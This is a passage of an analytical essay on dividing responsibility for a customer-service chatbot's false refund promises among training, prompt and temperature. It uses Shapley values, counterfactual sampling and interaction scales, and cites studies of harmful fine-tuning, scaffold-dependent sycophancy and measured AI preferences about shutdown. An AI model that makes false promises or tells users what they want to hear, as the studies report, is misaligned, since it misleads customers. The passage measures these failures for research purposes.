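Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several other ways to combine the two failure rates into a measure of a cause's strength. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, prefers the difference, r₁ − r₀, which Northcott's formula also gives. One of his arguments concerns outcomes of several kinds, such as passing an exam with or without honours. If a cause makes one kind more likely, including that kind in the outcome should increase the cause's measured strength. Sprenger proves that, among measures that rise with r₁ and fall with r₀, only those based on the difference meet this requirement.

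The probability of necessity doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the high temperature raises the rate of false promises of full refunds from 10% to 30%, and the rate for partial refunds from 20% to 30%. The temperature's probability of necessity is 67% for full refunds but falls to 50% when partial refunds are counted too, although the temperature makes both kinds of false promise more common. The difference in rates rises from 20 points for full refunds to 30 points for both kinds together.

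This is a good reason to use the difference when predicting the effects of a change, Sprenger's main concern, but not to reject necessity as a grade for a single failed run. A false promise of a partial refund is less likely to have needed the high temperature, so including such cases should lower the probability of necessity. Sprenger leaves open whether his preferred measure also suits attributing responsibility for single events.

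For one failing chatbot, the factors rank the same whether we measure them by difference, necessity or sufficiency. The failure rate with every factor present is always 60%, so all three measures depend only on the rate after we remove a factor. The choice of measure matters when we compare different chatbots. A factor that raises the failure rate from 1% to 2% has the same probability of necessity as one that raises it from 30% to 60%, but it adds only 1 percentage point instead of 30.

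Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, denies that causation comes in degrees but thinks causes can contribute to different degrees. He wants courts to make defendants pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the harm. Courts couldn't use degrees of responsibility this way without adjusting them, because they would assign the whole loss to each of two factors that have a degree of 1.

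### Holding the sampling draw fixed

A counterfactual about a single run has to keep the sampling draw the same, and Chatzi and colleagues do this with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. It works as follows:

1. The network computes the probability of every token in the usual way.
2. The sampler draws a separate random number for each token. It does this by picking a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u).
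3. The sampler adds each token's random number to the logarithm of its probability and chooses the token with the highest total.
4. The software saves the state of the random number generator, so that it can recreate the same numbers later, and moves on to the next token.

In symbols, if token t has probability pₜ and random number gₜ, the sampler chooses

$$\arg\max_t\,(\ln p_t+g_t)$$

This produces each token with exactly the probability the network assigned it. To find out what the chatbot would have written with a neutral prompt, we recompute the network's probabilities with that prompt and add the old random numbers to them.

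Suppose a single choice between "refunded" and "pending" decides whether a reply contains a false promise. The false word, "refunded", has a probability of 60% with the provoking prompt and 8% with the neutral one. In one run, the random numbers are 0.3 for "refunded" and 0.1 for "pending". In another, they are 3.0 and 0.1.

| Random numbers | Prompt | Total for "refunded" | Total for "pending" | Choice |
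|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | Provoking | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 0.1 = −0.82 | refunded |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | Neutral | −2.53 + 0.3 = −2.23 | −0.08 + 0.1 = 0.02 | pending |
| 3.0 and 0.1 | Provoking | −0.51 + 3.0 = 2.49 | −0.92 + 0.1 = −0.82 | refunded |
| 3.0 and 0.1 | Neutral | −2.53 + 3.0 = 0.47 | −0.08 + 0.1 = 0.02 | refunded |

Both runs fail with the provoking prompt. Without it, the run with 3.0 would still have failed, but the run with 0.3 would not have.

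The same method separates the sampling setting from the sampling draw. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the tokens' scores but leaves the random numbers unchanged, so an investigator can ask what the same draw would have produced at a lower temperature. The investigator can also swap in an earlier model, but only if it uses the same tokens, because each random number belongs to a token.

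Even with the same random seed, the software may restart its generator when the investigator edits a reply halfway through and lets the model continue, which gives the remaining tokens the wrong random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the generator's state at every token. If only the transcript was saved, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues can infer random numbers that could have produced it. Many sets of numbers fit the same transcript, so the method gives only a probability that the failure needed the prompt.

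Gumbel-max sampling favours the tokens the model actually chose. Chatzi and colleagues describe a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a chosen token stays chosen unless its probability falls relative to another token's. They consider this desirable because it keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. The property can fail if the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as many do. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), Gumbel-max sampling always makes the observed token more probable in the counterfactual than in a fresh draw. This can be misleading in a long reply, because the same word may mean something different after the text before it has changed.

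### When one random number decides the outcome

If only two tokens are possible, Gumbel-max sampling is equivalent to drawing a random number between 0 and 100 and choosing the false token whenever the number is below that token's percentage probability. We can extend this to the whole constructed table if we assume that a run fails whenever its number is below the failure rate for its combination of factors. A run with the number 5, for example, fails with all three factors (60%), with training and the prompt (30%) and with training and temperature (8%), but not with the prompt and temperature (4%).

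Removing the flawed training would prevent the failure in that run, so training's degree of responsibility is 1. Lowering the temperature alone would not prevent it, because training and the prompt would still be enough to cause it. If we first make the prompt neutral, the run still fails, but lowering the temperature then prevents the failure, because training alone fails only for numbers below 4. Temperature becomes decisive after one other change, so its degree is 1/2. The prompt's degree is also 1/2, because it becomes decisive once we lower the temperature.

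Repeating this for every number below 60 gives the following degrees.

| Random number | Failed runs (per 100 runs) | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 8 to 30 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 to 60 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the 60 failed runs | | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

The averages are slightly higher than the probabilities of necessity because a factor gets half credit in some runs that would have failed without it. Temperature's credit averaged 0.55 but varied widely between runs. It was decisive in 30 of the 60 failures and not a cause in 24.

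These figures treat the random number as a fixed background condition. If we count it as a factor that could have been different, it has a degree of 1 in every failed run, since a number above 60 would have prevented the failure. Temperature's average also rises, to 0.75, because in any run where temperature was not decisive, the single change of moving the random number to 45 would make it decisive. The chatbot is the same, so this rise comes only from adding the random number to the factors we allow to change.

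### Other ways to match the draws

Using one random number for all eight combinations is an example of a *coupling*, a rule that matches the draws under one condition with the draws under another. Many couplings fit the same failure rates. Pearce and Greenland explain why by counting the ways a person can respond to two exposures. The person either falls ill or stays well under each of the four combinations of exposures, which makes 16 possible patterns. A draw in the constructed table either leads to failure or doesn't under each of eight combinations, which makes 256 possible patterns, and eight failure rates can't determine how common each pattern is.

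Even two correct samplers can give very different answers. Suppose a chatbot must choose between "sorry", "refunded" and "pending", and only "refunded" makes a false promise. The probabilities are 10%, 20% and 70% with the provoking prompt and 40%, 20% and 40% with the neutral prompt, so the failure rate is 20% either way.

One sampler places the three words in that order along a line from 0 to 100 and picks the word on which a single random number lands. "Refunded" covers 10 to 30 with the provoking prompt and 40 to 60 with the neutral one. These ranges don't overlap, so every failure under the provoking prompt depended on that prompt. With Gumbel-max sampling, only 23% of the failures depended on it. With a fresh draw, 80% would have turned out differently. If we assumed that the prompt never prevents a failure, the share that depended on the prompt would be 0%.

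Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider the case where randomness is intrinsic, meaning that no hidden state determines what would have happened under other conditions. If there are also no hidden factors, a run's failure gives no information about how it would have gone with a different prompt. A factor's probability of necessity is then 100% minus the failure rate without that factor. In the constructed table, that is 96% for training, 92% for the prompt and 70% for temperature.

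If each of the eight combinations has its own independent random number, the expected degrees of responsibility are 0.97 for training, 0.93 for the prompt and 0.72 for temperature. With a single shared number, the first two are the same to two decimal places, but temperature's is 0.55. The coupling matters most for temperature because the chatbot still fails fairly often without it, so the coupling can change whether more of those runs would have failed.

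A chatbot's sampler usually gets its random numbers from a software generator, so its randomness is not intrinsic. An operator who has saved the generator's state can replay the same numbers with the neutral prompt, but may not learn much from the result. Once one token changes, the remaining numbers apply to a different text, and a long reply may be hardly more predictable than a fresh draw.

This creates a problem for any grade based on a single replay. Suppose an extra space in the prompt has no effect on the 60% failure rate but changes the text enough to act like a fresh draw. Removing the space would prevent 40% of the failures and cause just as many new ones. In a particular failed run, the space might have a degree of responsibility of 1. An investigator testing whether the provoking instruction mattered should therefore also try trivial changes to the prompt, and check how much more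 often removing the instruction prevents the failure than those changes do.

### How people assign responsibility

Lagnado and colleagues tested whether the degree of responsibility predicts people's judgments. They used a team game show in which each contestant had to click a moving dot a certain number of times within a time limit. Some teams won only if every member succeeded, some needed just one success, and others had mixed rules. Forty participants saw who had succeeded and rated how responsible one member, player A, was for the team's result.

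Chockler and Halpern's degree correlated at 0.77 with these ratings, compared with 0.74 for the but-for test. The difference is too small to show that the degree is better, especially since the two measures made nearly the same predictions in this experiment. A comparison within one type of team is more informative. Player A's average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make A decisive, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was already decisive. The but-for test can't explain why people held A responsible at all when A wasn't decisive.

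In other cases, people's judgments contradicted the theory. When all four members of a team failed and one success would have been enough to win, A's degree of responsibility was 1. When all four failed and the team had needed every member to succeed, A's degree was only 1/4, because the other three would have had to succeed before A's result mattered. Yet participants held A more responsible when the team had needed everyone to succeed.

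The refund chatbot that fails only when it has both flaws is like the team that needed one success, because getting either the training or the prompt right would have prevented the failure. The chatbot that fails when it has either flaw is like the team that needed everyone to succeed. If people judged the chatbots as they judged the teams, they would hold the flawed training more responsible when the provoking prompt would have caused the failure anyway, which is the opposite of what the degree of responsibility implies.

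Lagnado and colleagues explain this by adding *criticality*, which is how important a member seems to the team's success before anyone plays. A member whose success is essential has full criticality, and members who can replace one another share it. The correlation with people's ratings rose to 0.90 when criticality was combined with the degree of responsibility, and was 0.89 when it was combined with the but-for test.

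People don't seem to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the members of a team. Lagnado and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three members of a four-person team failed and the team lost. Participants blamed A, one of the three, less when the successful member could have replaced A than when the team needed both of them to succeed. If the three had been sharing a fixed amount of blame, it shouldn't have mattered which member succeeded.

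Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold someone responsible even when that person's contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome. In one game, players estimated the number of triangles in a picture, and those who were further off received more blame for a loss, even when a smaller error would also have missed the target. People seem to have judged both how well each player performed and what the performance changed. It is unclear whether they would judge a training run or a temperature setting the same way, since participants in these experiments judged only people.

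## What the failure is compared with and which factors are listed

All four positions rely on failure rates that depend on choices made before measuring. The shop compared its failing chatbot with a particular clean one, listed three factors, left everything else as it was, and measured failure rates in percentage points. Changing any of these choices can move the shares more than switching from the Shapley value to the scaled Penrose-Banzhaf index did.

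### The baseline

"Without the training" can mean at least three things. The shop used the model as it was before the flawed fine-tuning run. It could instead have used the base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, or a model retrained on better data.

Suppose the base model makes false promises in 10% of runs with a neutral prompt and low temperature, 20% with the provoking prompt alone, 12% with the high temperature alone, and 30% with both. The failing chatbot still fails in 60% of runs, but the baseline now fails in 10%, which leaves 50 points to divide. The Shapley values become 9 points for training, 28 for the prompt and 13 for temperature. Training's share falls from 26 points to 9 because "training" now covers all the post-training, including the earlier part that made the model more honest.

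Kaplan (2026) also had to choose a baseline in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of a small open model on subtly harmful answers to 6,000 medical questions, and another copy on correct answers to the same questions. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct answers 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful answers 62.3%. The refusal rate after harmful fine-tuning was therefore 24.8 points lower than the original model's, but 16.3 points lower than that of the copy trained on correct answers. Kaplan's main comparisons use the correctly trained copy as the baseline, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The test had only 35 requests, so the 8.5-point gap between the original and the correctly trained copy may be noise.

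*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses another baseline, a model fine-tuned on its own answers to the training questions. This model was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on harmless answers written by people, which suggests that the new content did more damage than the fine-tuning process itself.

Retraining also adds its own randomness. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. In the most extreme case, the resulting models complied with from 73% to 82% of harmful requests, though some of that spread came from sampling. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed more closely. On a test of whether the model turns down resources it doesn't need, harmful fine-tuning lowered the score by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with another.

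Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, removing some training data changes the whole distribution, and this change can be measured in more than one way. In a small demonstration, removing one example changed the average output most, while removing a different example changed the distribution most. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that the usual methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how an existing model would have behaved if trained on different data. It proposes holding the randomness of training fixed, much as Chatzi and colleagues hold the sampling draw fixed.

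Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, use another definition, based on what the model would be like if the developer had skipped one stage of training but still carried out the later ones. But a later stage may depend on an earlier one, as when a developer trains a model on its own answers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) discusses such cases, in which removing something early also changes the data the model learns from later. An investigator has to say whether the comparison keeps those later data the same before estimating anything.

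The prompt and the temperature have no natural "off" state. Pearce and Greenland similarly argue that no sex or ethnic group is the correct one to compare the others with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that neutral reference points are also rare in tabular data, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can greatly change the attribution.

Averaging over many alternatives still requires choosing which alternatives to include and how to weight them. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a hypothetical program that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are men and good at lifting. The program treats the two features identically, but nine in ten applicants are men and only half are good lifters. One method of calculating Shapley values replaces a missing feature with that of a random applicant. For a man who lifts well, it gives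 0.05 to his sex and 0.45 to his lifting, because a random replacement would probably also be a man. Another method treats every possible value as equally likely and gives 0.375 to each feature.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that this variety makes the proof of the Shapley value's uniqueness "meaningless". That seems too strong for the refund chatbot. The proof establishes one division for any given table of failure rates, but it doesn't determine which table the shop should use.

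People who look for the decisive mistake in an agent's run also need a correct run to compare it with. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the mistakes in 289 logs from teams of AI agents, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, for example, while another would accept starting with code.

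Finally, the shop might take a factor as given and leave it out of the comparison. If it regards the high temperature as part of the product, training adds 8 or 56 points depending on whether it comes before or after the prompt, for an average of 32. The prompt adds 4 or 52, for an average of 28. The total is still 60, but the 11 points assigned to temperature are now divided between training and the prompt.

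### The number of factors

Suppose the flawed run had two steps, both needed: collecting ratings that favoured reassuring answers, and training the model on those ratings. If we list the steps separately, the 24 points that depend on both training and the prompt now depend on three factors, two of which belong to training. Every other piece that training shares also gains a second training factor, and training's total rises by a third.

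But if either step would have been enough on its own, the two are substitutes, and together they get a smaller share than training got as a single factor.

| How we list the factors | Training | Prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as one factor | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Training as two steps, both needed | 34.7 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Training as two steps, either one enough | 17.3 | 29 | 13.7 |

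Merging factors also changes the shares. Some developers control both the training and the temperature. If we treat these two as a single factor, its share is 33 points, whereas their separate shares add up to 37.

In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem in markets for training data, where a supplier can profit from it. If two suppliers' data are valuable only together, each gets half under the Shapley value. A supplier who splits their data between two accounts, so that both are needed, gets two thirds, and with nine accounts would get nine tenths. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent suppliers from gaining by splitting.

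The Penrose-Banzhaf index does better before scaling. When we split training into two necessary steps, training's total stays at 24 points. But the prompt's score falls from 21 to 12 and temperature's from 9 to 5, so after we scale the three scores to add up to 60, the split raises training's share from 26.7 to 35.1.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating a training stage's effect as the sum of its steps' estimated effects, so cutting the stage into more steps can't change its total. However, this works because their approximation leaves out interactions between steps, which caused the problem.

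As a remedy, Burnat and Davidson propose grouping accounts before calculating any shares, using evidence such as near-identical data. In their tests on copied and nearly copied data, cheating suppliers received 1.74 times what they would have received honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with grouping. If a supplier splits the data into dissimilar pieces, the market would need other evidence, such as links between accounts.

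A shop could sensibly group the factors in a failure by who controls them or by which ones an engineer can change separately, but the two methods give different lists. In a dispute, a developer would gain from describing its training as one step, and the shop from describing it as many necessary steps.

### Factors left off the list

An investigator can also leave out a cause. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studies agents that handle payment problems for a merchant. In a typical failure, the agent checks whether a payment has gone through, sees it still listed as pending, checks again and closes the case. The payment had gone through a few minutes earlier, but the message reporting it was lost. The customer has paid but never receives the goods, and the merchant loses the value of the order plus a dispute fee.

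Sharma's agents work in a simulation whose messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. The agents are deterministic programs, not language models, so repairing one message can be the only change made when an episode is replayed. This makes the comparisons exact, but it is unclear how well the results apply to agents that behave differently from run to run.

Let L(π, w) be the loss when program π runs with the actual messages, w₀ the same case with every message repaired, and π* the best program that has no inside information. Sharma divides the loss as follows:

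$$L(\pi,w)=\bigl[L(\pi,w)-L(\pi,w_0)\bigr]+\bigl[L(\pi,w_0)-L(\pi^*,w_0)\bigr]+L(\pi^*,w_0)$$

The first bracket is the effect of faulty messages. The second is the effect of using this program instead of the best one, and the last term is what even the best program would lose. The three always add up to the total because the terms in between cancel. Either bracket can be negative, so the three aren't shares in the ordinary sense. The faults reduced overall losses for one program, which ships goods at the first sign of payment, because the missing message was sometimes the one it would have acted on.

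This split is exact, but it depends on the order of the steps. It repairs the messages before replacing the program, so a loss that needed both a faulty message and a poor program counts entirely against the messages. Replacing the program first would give another exact split, with that loss counted against the program. Sharma also acknowledges that the reference program is a choice. A better reference program would move some of the loss from the last term to the second bracket.

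Sharma built 545 episodes with known causes to compare attribution methods. In 365, faulty messages caused the agent to lose money. Of these, 169 had one harmful fault, 126 had two faults that were harmful only together, and 70 had two faults that were each enough to cause the loss. In the other 180, the agent lost money without any harmful fault. Every episode also contained harmless faults as decoys.

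One method replaced only the agent's own steps, one at a time, to estimate how much loss each replacement would have avoided. It attributed all 365 episodes caused by faulty messages to the agent, along with $114,383.40 in losses. No other attribution was possible because messages were not on its list of factors. Shah's method also examines the agent's steps, but this was not a test of Shah's software, which also lets an investigator replace a tool's result.

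Sharma then measured how much of the loss could be recovered by repairing the causes identified by each method. Repairing the single message with the largest effect recovered 82.4% of the $82,488.60 lost through faulty messages, and repairing the smallest set of messages sufficient to remove the loss recovered 100%. The agent-only method recovered 0%, partly because Sharma doesn't count an agent's step as something an operator can repair. In one episode, the agent-only method correctly showed that shipping the goods at once would have avoided a $28 loss, but the agent had no evidence at that point that the customer had paid. The Shapley value divided the $28 equally between two faulty messages, since repairing either would have prevented the loss.

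In 27.8% of the simulated episodes with losses from faulty messages (95% interval 23.3 to 32.3%), the faults interacted, meaning that the effects of repairing each message separately did not add up to the effect of repairing them all. The rate in real payment systems could be quite different.

The facts can rule out some lists of factors. Sharma first listed kinds of fault, such as delay and duplication, and worked out what each did on its own. Combining these effects failed to reproduce the actual sequence of messages in 199 of 240 episodes because the faults affected one another. For example, a duplicate's arrival time depends on how late the original was. Listing individual changes to messages instead reproduced the sequence in all 240 episodes.

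An unlisted condition can also hide the effect of a listed factor. Kaplan tested a copy of the model whose training answers were 75% harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, this copy turned down unneeded resources only 1.2 points less often than the copy trained on correct answers. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30.4 points. An investigator who tested only with reasoning on would conclude that the harmful training had almost no effect.

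### The scale

An investigator also has to decide what counts as a failure, and that choice can determine whether training gets a positive or negative share. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a small Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems was much less harmful than the initial model on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another.

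Two analyses of the same failures can disagree about whether the causes interact if they measure the failure rate on different scales. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of runs with neither the flawed training nor the provoking prompt, 5% with only the training, 10% with only the prompt and 50% with both. On a percentage scale, adding the two separate effects to the baseline gives 14%, so the interaction is 36 percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, there is no interaction, because the training multiplies the rate by 5 and the prompt multiplies it by 10, whether or not the other is present.

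The shares also depend on the scale. Using the Shapley value, training's share is 45% on the plain scale (22 of the 49 points above the baseline) and 41% on the logarithmic scale.

Lewontin allowed dividing an outcome into shares when the effects of its causes add up, but whether they add up depends on the scale. *Interaction 2023* (2023), a set of epidemiology course notes, points out that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Suppose the failure rate is 10% with neither cause, 20% with the training alone, 30% with the prompt alone and 40% with both. The effects add up in percentage points. But the training doubles the rate and the prompt triples it, so without interaction on the multiplicative scale the two together would give 60%, not 40%.

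Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. They warn against choosing a scale that nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction. Some interactions are not removable on any scale. In one study they cite, a type of hormone therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk among obese women. Any scale that keeps higher risks above lower ones will still show an increase in one group and a decrease in the other, so the two effects can never be equal. Researchers have found similar reversals between language models.

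The interaction between training and temperature in the constructed table isn't removable either, although no effect there changes sign. With a neutral prompt, raising the temperature leaves the clean chatbot's failure rate at 0 but raises the flawed one's from 4% to 8%. On any scale that preserves order, the first change is zero and the second is positive, so the effect of temperature still depends on training.

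### Which choices the facts can settle

Someone who takes Lewontin's side and reports only the table of failure rates doesn't need to choose a baseline, because the table contains every comparison. They still have to choose which factors to include. If they claim that the factors have no separate shares of the failure because they interact, they also need to name the scale on which they measure the interaction, unless no scale can remove it.

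An analysis of variance needs no single baseline, but it does need a population of chatbots. That population can be a matter of fact if the shop studies the versions it has deployed. If the shop builds its own test population, the list of factors affects the result. For example, splitting training into two necessary steps gives 16 combinations, and only a quarter of them have the full flaw. If all the combinations are weighted equally, training's share of the variance rises from 36.7% to 46.2%.

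The Shapley value depends on all four choices. The facts can show that a factor never changes the failure rate. Listing such a factor gives it a share of zero and leaves the other shares unchanged. But the facts don't determine whether to count training as one factor or two.

Grading each factor by the effect of removing it is less sensitive to some of these choices. A single run either fails or doesn't, so the scale doesn't affect the degree of responsibility. Undoing the flawed training lowers the failure rate by the same amount whether or not temperature is on the list, and undoing either of two necessary steps also lowers it by that amount. But we still have to choose a baseline for each removal. The degree of responsibility can also depend on which other factors we may change. In the earlier run with the random number 5, leaving temperature off the list lowers the prompt's degree from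 1/2 to 0, because the prompt was decisive only at the lower temperature.

### Fixing the choices by purpose

Merrick and Taly think a clear question can settle the baseline. If a student asks why an essay got a B+ and not an A−, the right comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. They apply this to a program that rejected a loan application. The applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing to the predicted risk of default when the baseline was all applications, but contributed 0.02 and 0.03 when it was accepted applications. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly treats different sets of reference cases as suited to different questions, with no one set right for every purpose.

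Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley value is always an answer to some question of this kind, even if the question is unstated. It explains why the outcome differs from what it would be with every factor absent. When a method represents absence by averaging over many cases, the comparison may be with an average prediction that no actual case would receive.

Even when the question is clear, there may be many reference cases, and averaging over them can hide large effects. In Merrick and Taly's example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average share because its positive and negative effects cancelled out, yet it had the largest effect in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

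The purpose of an analysis can also determine which scale to use. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes guidelines for medical studies that report a consensus that the additive scale is better for decisions about public health and treatment. Such decisions usually depend on how many people become ill. The shop has the same reason to count false promises in percentage points, since each one affects a customer.

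Berrington de González and Cox give an example in which the advice depends on the scale. In a study of lung cancer, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221 expected if the effects multiplied and not significantly above the 30.9 expected if they added. The researchers wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that these workers did not, because smoking added about the same absolute risk with or without asbestos. The absolute scale seems right for this question, but the conclusion is less secure. In the study's estimates, smoking added 32.9 times the baseline risk among exposed workers and 20.7 times among others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

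Stating a purpose helps less when people disagree about which question to ask. If a customer demands compensation, the developer can ask why the chatbot fails more often than it would with a neutral prompt, and attribute the whole difference to the prompt. The shop can ask why it fails more often than it did with the previous model, and attribute the whole difference to training. Both comparisons are accurate, so the two companies would first have to agree on which one to use in deciding who pays.

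## How strongly the factors interact in measured AI behaviour

Even if the developer and the shop agreed on a comparison, they could still disagree about how to divide the failure rate, but only if the factors interact. If the effects were nearly additive, the different methods of dividing it would give nearly the same result. How much the dispute matters in practice therefore depends on how strongly the factors interact in real AI systems, which researchers can measure.

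### Opposite effects behind a small variance share

Companies often run a model inside a *scaffold*, software that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's draft. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split a question into parts, answered each separately and combined the results.

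A scaffold mainly changes the prompts a model receives, so this tests how prompts interact with training. The test is rough because the six models differ in much more than one training run. Gringras set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5.2, which doesn't accept a temperature setting.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The sycophancy results show that scaffolds can still matter despite this small share. In those results, an answer counts as a failure if it sides with the user's stated views or if the scoring software couldn't read it.

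| Model | Failure rate, direct (%) | Failure rate, map-reduce (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 67.8 | +16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4 | 69.6 | +4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 54.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 89.0 | 70.2 | −18.8 |
| All five | 66.2 | 65.8 | −0.4 |

One scaffold made Opus much worse and Llama 4 much better on the same 500 questions. A scaffold's variance share reflects its average effect, in which these two changes nearly cancel.

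The interaction between model and scaffold also explained only 0.5% of the variance across the whole study. One reason is that most of the models, scaffolds and benchmarks showed nothing so dramatic. Another is that Gringras analysed individual answers, each either safe or unsafe, and 77.6% of the variance was among answers from the same model, scaffold and benchmark. At temperature 0, most of that variance probably comes from differences between questions.

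Comparing only Opus and Llama 4, with and without map-reduce, shows how much this second reason matters. The four failure rates average 69.5%, so the variance among individual answers is 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212. Each rate is 8.9 points away from what it would be if the effects of model and scaffold simply added together, so the interaction has a variance of 0.089² = 0.0079. The interaction is strong enough to turn a 17-point rise into a 19-point fall, yet it accounts for only 3.7% of the variance among answers. It accounts for 44% of the variance among the four rates.

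Such an interaction greatly affects the results of the other methods. Suppose a company replaces Opus answering directly with Llama 4 in the map-reduce scaffold, and its failure rate rises by 19.2 points, from 51.0% to 70.2%. If we change the scaffold first, it adds 16.8 points and the new model adds 2.4. If we change the model first, it adds 38.0 points and the scaffold subtracts 18.8. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the model 20.2 points and the scaffold −1.0. A manager could easily conclude from the −1.0 that the scaffold makes little difference, when it raises Opus's failure rate by 16.8 points and lowers Llama 4's by 18.8.

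To explain the opposite effects, Gringras examined how the models split up the questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the questions, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Llama 4 failed 64.2% of the time when it left these details out and 87.6% of the time when it repeated them. Map-reduce may therefore have helped Llama 4 by hiding the user's opinion from most of its intermediate steps. Gringras points out that this is only a correlation, because the questions that led a model to repeat the user's views may have differed in other ways.

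Some of the interaction on other benchmarks came from the way Gringras measured safety. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the sub-questions. On a sample of 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, putting the options back recovered 91% of the safety that Opus had lost, 40% of what GPT-5.2 had lost, and none of what Llama 4 had lost. The shop's customers don't send multiple-choice questions, so the shop shouldn't expect map-reduce to affect its chatbot in the same way.

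In a further experiment, Gringras gave all six models 300 questions about social bias and called each model four times per question, with either mild or very insistent instructions to check for bias. The insistent wording raised Opus's error rate from 5.0% to 6.0% and Mistral's from 10.7% to 33.3%. The models more often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. Because only the instructions differed, this is better evidence of an interaction between prompt and model than the comparison of whole scaffolds.

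Some interactions were small. On the sycophancy test, the ReAct scaffold changed the failure rates of four of the five models by no more than 2.2 points. For those four, every method would give the scaffold a small share, so the company's choice of method would hardly matter.

### How the question is asked

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports a far larger figure for an interaction. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as being shut down or losing its memory between conversations. The questions came in five formats, such as choosing between two outcomes or saying how much of one outcome the model would trade for another, and each was repeated five times at temperature 1. Hung attributes 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model from another to the three-way interaction of model, question format and outcome.

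That percentage is based on only two components of the variance. One is the part of a model's distinctive preferences that stays the same in every format, with a variance of 0.0279. The other is the part that changes with the format, with a variance of 0.1963. The second is 0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6% of their sum, but only 18.6% of the total variance in the scores, less than the 31.1% that comes from repeating the same question.

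Random error can look like an interaction, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single set of preferences that every format measured. The figure averaged 27.8% in these simulations. It was below 36.5% in 95% of them and never above 44.2%, so chance is a poor explanation for the observed 87.6%. The observed figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when any one model, any one format or a group of four unusual outcomes was left out.

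The 87.6% figure covers only five of the eight models. The analysis needs a score in every cell, so Hung had to exclude Claude, Llama and Hermes (a model built on Llama's weights). Claude refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered zero to every trade-off question that Hung could score. Hermes reached the length limit in 32.4% of its responses. Refusals were more common in some formats than in others, so they partly reflect an interaction between model and format, but the 87.6% excludes them.

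Hung put the scores on a common scale separately for each model and format, which removed any difference between the models' average scores before the analysis. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's training has little effect on its answers. The study also measured preferences, not failures.

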